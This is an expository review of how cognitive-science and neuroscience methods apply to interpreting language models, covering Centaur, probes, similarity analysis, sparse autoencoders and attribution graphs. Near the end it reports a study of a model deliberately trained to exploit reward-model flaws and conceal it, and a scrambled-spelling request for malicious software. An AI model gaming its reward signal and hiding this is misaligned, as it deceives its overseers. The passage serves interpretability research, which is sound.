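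A year later, the researchers repeated some of the tasks with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*). o1 did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. The researchers also measured the length of its hidden reasoning, which is similar to measuring a person's response time. o1 was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for second letters, the rarer task, suggesting a difference in difficulty that accuracy alone didn't show.

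GPT-4 and o1 are both far behind the best current models. A model that can run code could decode any shift cipher with a few lines of Python, and its score would then not measure the effect of probability. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions of such tasks should be harder for language models than others, not that the models can't do them. To look for the effect in a 2026 model, an experimenter would have to find tasks on which it still makes mistakes, or measure how much reasoning it needs.

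Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that we can infer little about how a model performs a task from knowing what task it learned. The small network that learned clock arithmetic supports their argument, since its method changed during training while its task stayed the same. The cipher results are consistent with this, because McCoy and colleagues explicitly analyzed the problem being solved and did not claim that a model computes the two terms of Bayes' rule separately. Their approach can predict where errors will occur without identifying the algorithm that produces them.

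### Centaur, a model of human choices

In the experiments described so far, researchers wanted to understand the language model itself. Language models can also serve as models of people, and Yetman points out that cognitive scientists have used AI systems in both roles for decades. The most ambitious recent attempt to model people this way is Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a single model that can predict behaviour in any experiment someone can describe in words.

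Binz and colleagues turned 160 psychology experiments into text. The dataset, Psych-101, contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Each entry gives the instructions and then everything one participant saw and did, trial by trial. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left its original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. The training penalty was the usual $-\log p$, but it applied only to the tokens that recorded a human choice, so training did not reward better predictions of the instructions.

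The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average penalty on their choices was 0.44, which corresponds to giving the choice a person made a probability of about 64 per cent. Specialised cognitive models, each built for one kind of task, averaged 0.56, or about 57 per cent. Centaur did better than these models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, almost as good as the specialised models.

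Centaur also worked on experiments that were not in its training data. One used three slot machines, although Psych-101 contained no task with exactly three. Centaur's penalty was 0.42, against 0.98 for the specialised model, which was barely better than the 1.10 expected from guessing at random among three options. The comparison slightly favours Centaur, because the specialised model's settings came from a task with two machines, and a psychologist would normally adjust them to the new data. In a test of logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101, Centaur's penalty was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92.

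### Whether prediction is enough

The main criticism of Centaur is that it could predict what people do without working the way they do. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. Bowers compares people and Centaur to an analogue and a digital clock, which can show the same time using different mechanisms. Recalling digits is a good test of this difference because a person has to hold them in mind, while a transformer can use attention to copy them from the prompt. A model that had learned how human memory works should have forgotten most of the digits.

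Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also disputes the inference that a model that reproduces human behaviour shares the mechanisms behind it, and says that anyone interpreting such a model's performance must examine its training data closely.

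Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions on the four tasks where it predicted people best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and when they replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time. When they deleted everything except the participant's choices, it still beat the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat a choice or switch.

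The result with the order to choose J is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices, and the record in the prompt showed a participant who plainly did not choose J every time. After a few trials, a good predictor should give the instruction little weight. The result with only the choices is stronger evidence that some of Centaur's advantage over the specialised models can come from habits in the sequence of key presses, which may have nothing to do with the learning or reasoning the experiment was about. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it was using at least some of what the text described.

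The published paper claims less than some of the criticism implies. Pirolli notes that the preprint called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition and that the published version softened this claim. The published version describes a predictive model as a first step, which researchers still have to turn into a theory. To try to show that Centaur does more than continue a record of human choices, the researchers also had it play whole experiments by itself, feeding its own choices back in. On a task with two slot machines, it earned about as much as people did and showed a similar amount of directed exploration, which GPT-3 had lacked. In a study where people had found it easier to predict other people than an artificial player, Centaur predicted 64 per cent of the human responses and only 35 per cent of the artificial ones. A tendency to repeat the last key press could not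 easily produce either result, though neither result reveals the process inside the model.

Binz and colleagues' best answer to the critics is a demonstration that Centaur can help find an explanation even if it is not one itself. In the experiment, people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues prompted a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe what the participants were doing. The description it generated was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula and measured its fit with the Akaike information criterion, on which lower is better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so the formula missed some predictable behavior.

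They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert, so they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and trusting the best expert. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and a person can read it. This method, *scientific regret minimisation*, requires Centaur only to predict well enough to show where a proposed explanation falls short, not to think like a human. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) recommends it for the same purpose.

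*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method in which an ordinary language model, with no extra training on human choices, writes cognitive models as short programs. These programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best handmade models, so psychologists may not need Centaur. If this holds across many more experiments, they will have models that predict behaviour well and that they can also understand.

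### Tools for each of Marr's levels

Ku and colleagues, who include Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University, want to turn scattered experiments like these into a toolkit organised by Marr's levels. At the level of the problem, they recommend starting from the training task, as the cipher study did, or from the rules that an ideal solution would obey. For any two events, for instance, probabilities should satisfy

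$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

Adding the probabilities of two events, then subtracting the probability that both happen and the probability that at least one happens, should give zero. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 0.6, of wind at 0.5, of both at 0.4 and of at least one at 0.8 gets −0.1, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. GPT-4's estimates gave results that differed from zero systematically, and in much the same way as people's do. A theory of the algorithm then has to explain the size and direction of such errors.

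Researchers borrow methods from cognitive psychology to study the level of representation and algorithm. One method is to collect similarity ratings for pairs of items, then arrange the items as points so that the distances between them match the ratings. People rate two musical notes as less similar the further apart they are in pitch, except that notes an octave apart seem similar. These ratings fit a helix that rises with pitch and completes one turn per octave. GPT-3's ratings also gave a helix, although it had learned about music only from text.

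Another test is meant to get past the polite answers that developers train models to give. When researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether women are bad at management, it advised against stereotypes. When they asked it to assign words to "Julia" or "Ben", it often gave "home" and "wedding" to Julia and "office" and "salary" to Ben. Ku and colleagues take this as evidence of a hidden association. Construct validity is a concern with this test as well. The human version measures how quickly people pair the words, because speed is hard to fake, whereas GPT-4 only chose a name for each word. Its choices might reflect an attitude that affects its other decisions, or only its knowledge of which words tend to appear together. The researchers did find effects on later decisions, which is the kind of evidence needed to validate the test.

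Findings about people can also suggest where a model will fail, including on tasks that few engineers would think to test. People do worse at some tasks, such as recognising faces and learning which strings of letters follow a hidden grammar, when they put their reasoning into words. Ku and colleagues report that language models also do worse at these tasks when they write out their reasoning, although doing so usually helps them.

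GPT-3's similarity ratings fit a helix, but many different internal arrangements could produce the same ratings, so researchers can't tell from the ratings whether its activations also form a helix. To find out, they have to record from the units, which Ku and colleagues assign to Marr's level of implementation.

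## Recording from units and decoding what they represent

Researchers would have to record GPT-3's activations to find out whether these also form a helix. Neuroscientists began by recording from single cells, and the first people to look inside networks likewise began with single units.

### Edges, curves and clocks

Olah and colleagues looked for the stimuli that excited a family of units in InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves, as Hubel and Wiesel had done with edge-detecting cells in cats. Almost everyone already accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many researchers doubted reports of units for ears or faces. Curve detectors were a good test because they fall between the two.

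Three of the tests came from visual neuroscience. The researchers collected the photographs that excited a unit most, drew artificial curves to see which ones it responded to, and rotated images to plot tuning curves. As a curve turned away from one unit's best angle, that unit's activation fell and its neighbour's rose. The tests make up for one another's weaknesses. Many of the photographs that most excited one curve unit showed clocks, so someone looking only at the photographs might have taken it for a clock detector. But a drawn curve alone, at the right angle, could raise a unit's activation up to 24 standard deviations above the average.

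One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations. When the unit was strongly active, the image nearly always contained a curve. Weak activations were much more common and harder to explain. The images he labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the unit's activation, weighted by strength. Some of the rest was labelling error, because after hundreds of curves he saw afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. Olah and colleagues concluded that any other kind of stimulus that activates the unit must do so rarely or weakly, but they could not rule one out.

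### A neuron for Jennifer Aniston

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from single neurons in eight people with epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted the electrodes to find where the seizures began, so the researchers could not choose where to record. Each session lasted about half an hour. In the first, they showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. In a later session they showed about 89 pictures, including several views of whatever had made a neuron respond.

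Over 21 sessions they recorded 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and the rest from small groups of neurons that the electrodes could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One neuron fired about five spikes on average when the patient saw pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and was nearly silent for most of the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name.

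Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each neuron stands for one person. Some neurons responded to two people, and half an hour was only long enough to test a tiny fraction of what a patient knows. The researchers were also suspicious of how quickly they had found pictures that worked. If a patient knows 10,000 people and things, and a neuron responds to only one of them, a set of 94 pictures has less than a one in 100 chance of including it. Yet 13 per cent of the signals responded to something. The rate was this high partly because later sessions reused pictures that had already worked, but many of these neurons probably also respond to things the researchers did not show.

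An electrode can also pick up spikes from more than one neuron, a problem that does not arise in artificial networks. The wire that recorded the Aniston neuron also recorded one that responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Quian Quiroga points out in *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL* that without good software to separate their spikes, the two would have looked like a single source responding to both people.

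CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, has units that resemble these neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe one that responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man, to spiders and to the written word "spider". To study another, which responds to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 images by hand. More than 90 per cent of the images that excited it very strongly were related to Trump. Pictures of his vice-president, Mike Pence, excited it less.

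OpenAI published visualisations and examples for every unit in this version of CLIP, which no neuroscientist could do for a human hippocampus. But people still have to examine them. Goh and colleagues classified a sample of 50 units from a layer of thousands to estimate how many they could interpret. They could interpret 76 per cent, another 18 per cent responded to several different things, and they could not explain the remaining 6 per cent. Because the sample was so small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere between 64 and 88 per cent.

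In the course notes *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), Feucht finds it a little strange to treat these units as counterparts of the Halle Berry neuron. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, so abstract units are less surprising there. The human findings are also contested. According to Feucht, Gabriel Kreiman, who took part in the 2005 study, has come to doubt this line of work.

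### What a search of single units misses

A network can represent something without having a unit for it. The units that detect curves in InceptionV1 leave gaps in the range of angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve detectors that fill such gaps, but these are combinations of units, so examining units one at a time would not reveal them. Similarly, OpenAI reports that CLIP can often recognise photographs of San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, but its researchers found no San Francisco unit. They also found no neat combination of units for ideas such as "California" and "city" that represents San Francisco.

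The same thing happens in brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues of the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and following rules. Rigotti and colleagues left out the neurons that were individually selective for a feature of the task, and could still decode that feature from the activity of the others.

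An invented example shows how this is possible. A monkey has to remember a picture, either a cup or a key, while following one of two rules. Two neurons fire the following numbers of spikes:

| Trial | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cup, rule 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Key, rule 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Cup, rule 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Key, rule 2 | 10 | 2 |

Each of the two neurons averages 6 spikes for cups and 6 for keys, so a researcher looking for cup neurons would discard both. But the researcher could identify the picture every time by comparing them, because they fire equally for cups and unequally for keys.

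Neuron A has *mixed selectivity*, which means that it responds to several variables in combination. Neuroscientists tend to regard this as useful. A cell that only adds and subtracts its inputs can't tell whether A and B are equal. But suppose a third neuron, C, fires 10 spikes for a cup under rule 1 and 2 spikes otherwise. Then

$$2C - A - B$$

is 0 for every cup and −8 for every key, so even a very simple cell can read out the picture. With many neurons that mix the variables in different ways, the rest of the brain can read out many different things from the same population.

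A *polysemantic unit* responds to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemanticity differs from mixed selectivity, although He and colleagues treat them as similar. Neuron A's response depends on the combination of picture and rule, both of which are present in every trial, but the InceptionV1 unit responds to a cat or a car alone. Experimenters also define mixed selectivity in terms of variables they chose, whereas a unit counts as polysemantic if the people examining it can't see what its stimuli have in common. They may have missed a common feature, as Olah and colleagues did at first with a puzzling family of units. They later noticed that each unit responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background.

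Interpretability researchers mostly see polysemantic units as an obstacle. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. The usual explanation for such units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

Even a unit that responds to only one kind of thing may not matter much to the network. Researchers often measure selectivity as

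$$\frac{\mu_{\text{best}} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\text{best}} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{best}}$ is the unit's average activation for the class of images that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. Averages of 8 and 2 give a selectivity of 0.6. According to Hu and colleagues, Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the network's performance, and a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty supports the same conclusion.

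Feucht and Bau describe a network that classifies scenes, in which removing one "snow" unit lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 per cent. This result and the finding above could both be right, even though they seem to conflict, because they measure importance differently. In a classifier with 300 equally common classes, a loss of 9 percentage points on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.03 points.

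### Decoders and probes

If information is spread across many cells, researchers can train a classifier to read it from all of them at once. Functional brain imaging measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called *voxels*, each containing a great many neurons. Researchers used to look mainly for voxels that became more active during a task. In *multi-voxel pattern analysis*, they test whether the pattern of activity across voxels shows what the person was seeing or doing.

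Suppose two voxels give readings of (2, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 3) for three faces, and (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 4) for three houses. A reading of 2 or 3 in either voxel could mean a face or a house. But the first reading minus the second is 1 for every face and −1 for every house. A linear decoder finds such a rule from examples. It computes a weighted sum of the readings, as a unit does with its inputs, and training adjusts the weights until the sum is positive for faces and negative for houses. Researchers then test the decoder on trials that weren't used in training.

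A probe is the same classifier with activations in place of voxel readings. Activations are much better data, since a voxel combines the activity of many neurons. Researchers also know how the next part of the network processes the activations, so they could design a probe that processes them in a similar way, as He and colleagues suggest. Neuroscientists can only guess how one brain region processes signals from another.

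A decoder can also show how the information is represented. Researchers can train it under some conditions and test it under others, as Bernardi and colleagues did in 2020. If a decoder that learned to tell cups from keys under rule 1 also works under rule 2, the representation of the picture does not depend on the rule. A decoder that relied on neuron A would fail this test completely, because A's response to each picture reverses when the rule changes. Neuroscientists also train decoders on one moment of a trial and test them on another to see whether the code stays the same over time.

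They also build *encoding models*, which do the reverse, predicting neural activity from features of the stimulus. He and colleagues find these models comparatively rare in interpretability research and think they would be useful there. An encoding model built from all the features found in a layer would show how much of the layer's activity those features leave unexplained.

### Decodable information that goes unused

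A successful decoder shows that information is present in a brain or network, not that the brain or network uses it. Similarly, a good enough program can extract the text from a photograph of a page, even though the camera that took it cannot read. Researchers in both fields have often overlooked this distinction.

Hu and colleagues give evidence from both brains and artificial networks that information which can be decoded may not affect behaviour. In 2018, Grootswagers and colleagues decoded the category of an object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised the objects. In 2021, Ravichander and colleagues found that language-processing networks encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. That same year, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the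 information matters to the model's behaviour.

In a language model, this might happen with a word that has two meanings. Keller and Eisenmann explain that the activations for "bat" may at first carry features of both animals and sport, and that attention may remove the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A probe on an early layer could therefore detect an animal in a report of a baseball game, even though later layers had dropped the animal features.

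A powerful probe may also score well by learning the task from its own training examples instead of reading an answer that the network has already computed. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this. For a part-of-speech probe, for example, a researcher gives each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be a 3 and "run" always a 1. The network cannot have represented these labels, so the probe can only do well by memorising them.

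Suppose one probe scores 97 per cent on parts of speech and 90 per cent on the arbitrary labels, while a simpler probe scores 95 and 60 per cent. The simpler probe gives better evidence about the network because the gap between its two scores is 35 points, compared with 7 for the other probe.

A control task cannot show whether the network uses the information that the probe finds. Researchers can get somewhat better evidence of use by checking whether the decoder's output predicts behaviour, including mistakes. If the decoder outputs "key" on the trials when the monkey wrongly chooses the key, the recorded activity is more likely to be part of the decision, though it could still be a copy of a decision made elsewhere.

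### Probing language models for grammar

An ordinary probe of a large language model may use thousands of units in a layer, which makes its results hard to interpret. Wes Gurnee and colleagues therefore used *sparse probes*, which can use only a few units, or just one. According to Feucht and Bau, Gurnee's team found single units in the middle layers for features such as whether a text is Python code. Many units in early layers responded to several unrelated sequences of tokens.

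Sparse probes depend on the researcher's choice of categories. A small model might have one feature for text in capital letters, whereas a large one might have separate features for acronyms, constants in code and people shouting online. A search for a single "capitals" unit in the large model could fail because its features are more specific than the researcher's category.

In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for units linked to parts of speech in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which has 32 layers of 14,336 units each. They used unfinished sentences in which the next word clearly had to be a noun, a verb, an adjective or an adverb. For each sentence, they estimated how much every unit contributed to the predicted category and kept the top 5 per cent. In each layer, they selected the 100 units that appeared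 most often for each category and discarded those whose counts showed no significant link to the categories. They report that a classifier using the remaining units could reliably predict the category of the next word in new sentences. Every layer contained such units, some of them highly specialised.

Saki Norouzi and colleagues compare their findings with studies of brain damage and brain imaging, in which nouns and verbs depend on partly different regions. Their evidence for specialised units has two weaknesses. First, the selection leaves up to 12,800 candidates, and at the threshold they used, about 640 would pass the test by chance even if none had any link to grammar. Second, the classifier's inputs show which units contributed most to the model's predicted category, so they may already contain information about the answer. A probe trained on raw activations, with a control task, would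 avoid this second problem. The researchers also compared switching off the selected units with switching off random ones, which is a better test of whether the model uses the selected units.

Llama 3 dates from 2024, and its 8-billion-parameter version is far smaller than the best open models of 2026.

### Comparing two systems that share no parts

A decoder trained on one system can't be used on another, because the neurons in a brain region don't naturally correspond to the units in a network layer. *Representational similarity analysis* avoids this problem by comparing how each system relates the stimuli to one another, instead of matching neurons to units.

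In an invented experiment, researchers show the same four pictures to an animal and to a network. They record three neurons and two units:

| Picture | Three neurons | Two units |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8, 6, 1 | 1, 9 |
| Dog | 7, 7, 2 | 2, 7 |
| Car | 1, 2, 9 | 9, 2 |
| Lorry | 2, 1, 7 | 8, 3 |

They first calculate, within each system, how different its responses to each pair of pictures are. One simple way is to add up the differences. For the cat and the dog, the three neurons differ by 1, 1 and 1, so the dissimilarity is 3. Four pictures form six pairs, which the researchers rank from most similar to least similar:

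| Pair | Neurons | Rank | Units | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Car and lorry | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog and lorry | 16 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Cat and lorry | 17 | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| Dog and car | 18 | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Cat and car | 19 | 6 | 15 | 6 |

Finally they compare the two sets of ranks. With $n$ pairs whose ranks differ by $d$, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

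Four of the pairs differ by one rank, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is $1 - 24/210$, or about 0.89. A score of 1 would mean both systems put the pairs in the same order. The two systems represent the pictures in a similar way, although they have different numbers of parts and nobody has matched a unit to a neuron.

This is very weak evidence because it comes from only four pictures. There are 24 ways to match the network's four patterns to the pictures, and eight of them keep the two animals together and the two vehicles together, so the same grouping would appear by chance one time in three. Real studies use many more stimuli; 100 pictures, for example, give 4,950 pairs.

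The result also depends on the choice of pictures. If both animals stood on grass and both vehicles on a road, the two systems could agree because both responded to the background. The measure of dissimilarity matters too. Many researchers use one minus the correlation between two patterns, which ignores overall strength. By that measure, responses of 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 6 are identical, although the differences between them add up to 6.

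Neuroscientists also use the method to compare brain regions. In one study that He and colleagues describe, Samborska and colleagues found that the prefrontal cortex represented what several tasks had in common, while the hippocampus related this to the current task. Other researchers use the method to measure how closely networks resemble brains.

### What recordings can establish

With well-chosen stimuli and controls, recordings can show that a system distinguishes cups from keys, where and when it does so, and whether the distinction carries over to new conditions. Showing that information is absent is harder, because a decoder may fail if it is the wrong kind or, in a brain, if the electrodes missed the relevant cells.

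Recordings alone can't show what would happen if the cells were silent. The Jennifer Aniston neuron responds very reliably to who is in a picture, but evidence from patients suggests that people don't need such neurons to recognise a face. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found these neurons in the medial temporal lobe, and patients who have lost parts of it on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive images normally. The researchers suggested that the neurons help to turn what a person sees into long-term memories.

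## Splitting network activity into features and circuits

A probe can only find features that a researcher thought to look for, so interpretability researchers adapted a method from vision science to identify features directly from the activations.

### Sparse coding in vision

Hubel and Wiesel had shown that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, but not why the brain should use edges rather than some other pattern. In 1996 Olshausen and Field suggested an answer, which was that edges make it possible to describe a natural scene with only a few active elements. They cut small patches out of photographs of natural scenes and had a program search for a set of basic patterns from which it could rebuild every patch. If $I$ is a patch, $\phi_i$ are the patterns and $a_i$ is the amount of each pattern, the program minimised

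$$\Big\| I - \sum_i a_i\phi_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction. $S$ is a penalty that grows as an amount moves away from zero, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The program started with random patterns. It found the best amounts for some patches, adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce the error, then repeated both steps.

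Most of the patterns turned into short edges, each with its own position, angle and width, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. Principal component analysis, which has no penalty on the number of active elements, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch. Edges weren't built into the program, so they must have come from the photographs and the penalty. The result doesn't prove that the cortex minimises the same quantity as the program.

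### Three features in two dimensions

Interpretability researchers expected a sparse description to work because they suspected that polysemantic units result from superposition, in which the directions of features overlap.

Two units are enough to show how this works. Suppose they have to store three features, and training has given the features these directions, 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad v_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad v_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

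To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adds the results. When only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference. A rectifier, the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes them. When two features are present, it can't repair the damage:

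| Features present | Readings | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Each feature appears at half its true strength when two are present, and when three are present their directions cancel, so the layer appears to contain no features.

Superposition therefore suits features that seldom occur together. If each of the three is independently present 5 per cent of the time, interference affects about one in twenty of the cases where any feature is present. That share rises to more than half if each is present half the time. Most topics are absent from most text, so a language model could store many features this way. With thousands of dimensions, it also has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions.

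Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that units with several meanings can arise even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own, so finding such units does not prove superposition.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder applies Olshausen and Field's idea to activations instead of photographs. Let $h$ be the list of activations at one place in the network for one token. The autoencoder first turns $h$ into a longer list of feature strengths, $z$, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

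$$z = \max(0,\; Wh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz$$

$W$ and $b$ are the weights and constants of the first step. Each column of $D$ is the direction of one feature, and all the columns together make up the *dictionary*. $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to minimise, on average over many tokens,

$$\| h - \hat h \|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ again sets how much they count.

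In the example with three features, the directions add up to zero, so the activations (1, 0) equal both $v_1$ and $2v_1 + v_2 + v_3$. The strengths add up to 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which is the true one. Developers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, without making anything sparser.

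The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If a feature's true strength is 1 and nothing else is active, training minimises $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, where $z$ is the autoencoder's estimate. The minimum is at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ the estimate is 0.9. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest strengths for each token.

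Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best feature strengths for every patch, but Barez and colleagues explain that such a search would be too slow for modern language models. A sparse autoencoder calculates the strengths in one step and loses some accuracy as a result. When the first two features are present, a search could find that each has strength 1. No single step of the form above can give the correct strengths both for every pair of features and for each feature on its own.

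After training, researchers or another language model read the passages on which each feature is most active and name the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to language models and noted that similar methods had been used earlier on the visual cortex. In October 2023 Anthropic published a dictionary for a one-layer transformer and reported in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that it yielded a large number of interpretable features. The layer had 512 units, and the dictionary Anthropic examined most closely had about 4,000 features. In 2024 the company trained a dictionary with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models.

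### From features to circuits

A dictionary lists features but does not show how the network combines them. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the autoencoder with a *transcoder*. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it is given, whereas a transcoder uses a few active features to predict the output of a layer's units from their input. In their version, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later layers, so one feature can represent a signal that the network repeats across layers.

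They then swapped all the ordinary units of an 18-layer language model for 10 million such features. This *replacement model* chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it left out tokens that the original had predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence. But a model that disagrees half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so for each prompt they added a correction for what the features failed to reproduce. They also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on each earlier word. With these changes, the output matched the original's exactly.

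With attention fixed, the influence of one feature $s$ on another feature $t$ is a simple product,

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the first and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight that links them on this prompt. Suppose a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 affects an "Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5, a "capital" feature with an activation of 3 affects it with a weight of 0.4, and the correction contributes −0.2. The Austin feature then receives 2 + 1.2 − 0.2, or 3, and two thirds of that comes from Texas. Ameisen and colleagues calculate all these influences and draw them as an *attribution graph*. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so a program removes the least important parts. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20 per cent.

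An attribution graph is an attempt to show which influences in a neural network mattered on one occasion, whereas the wiring diagram of the 6502 chip showed which influences between transistors were possible.

### Austin, a rabbit and a hidden goal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million features to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The graph had a path from Dallas features to Texas features, and from Texas and capital features to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as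 well as the two steps.

In another case, the model had to follow a line ending in "grab it" with a rhyming line, and wrote one ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, though they had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". Interfering with the same features at other positions had no effect. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features.

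A third case is closer to what people want from such tools. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the *reward model*, the program that scores a language model's answers during training, and not to reveal this. One flaw was that the reward model gave higher scores to poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented these flaws. It was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one when they gave the model the same texts without the conversational format. Suppressing this feature and several related ones lowered the probability of the extra verse from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent.

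These are successes the researchers chose to present. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also warn that if their method found nothing wrong with a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

### Where the graphs fail

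The method's most serious gap is attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the model will predict "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why attention picked out that word. Researchers had already explained this mechanism in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the new method is a step backwards in this respect. The same problem arises with multiple-choice questions, where the graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as correct, but not how the model determined this.

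A second gap is the activity that the features do not reproduce, which Ameisen and colleagues call "dark matter". For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. In some prompts, this error hides almost everything the model does. When they used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask the model for malicious software, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error correction, and they couldn't trace the source of the model's refusal.

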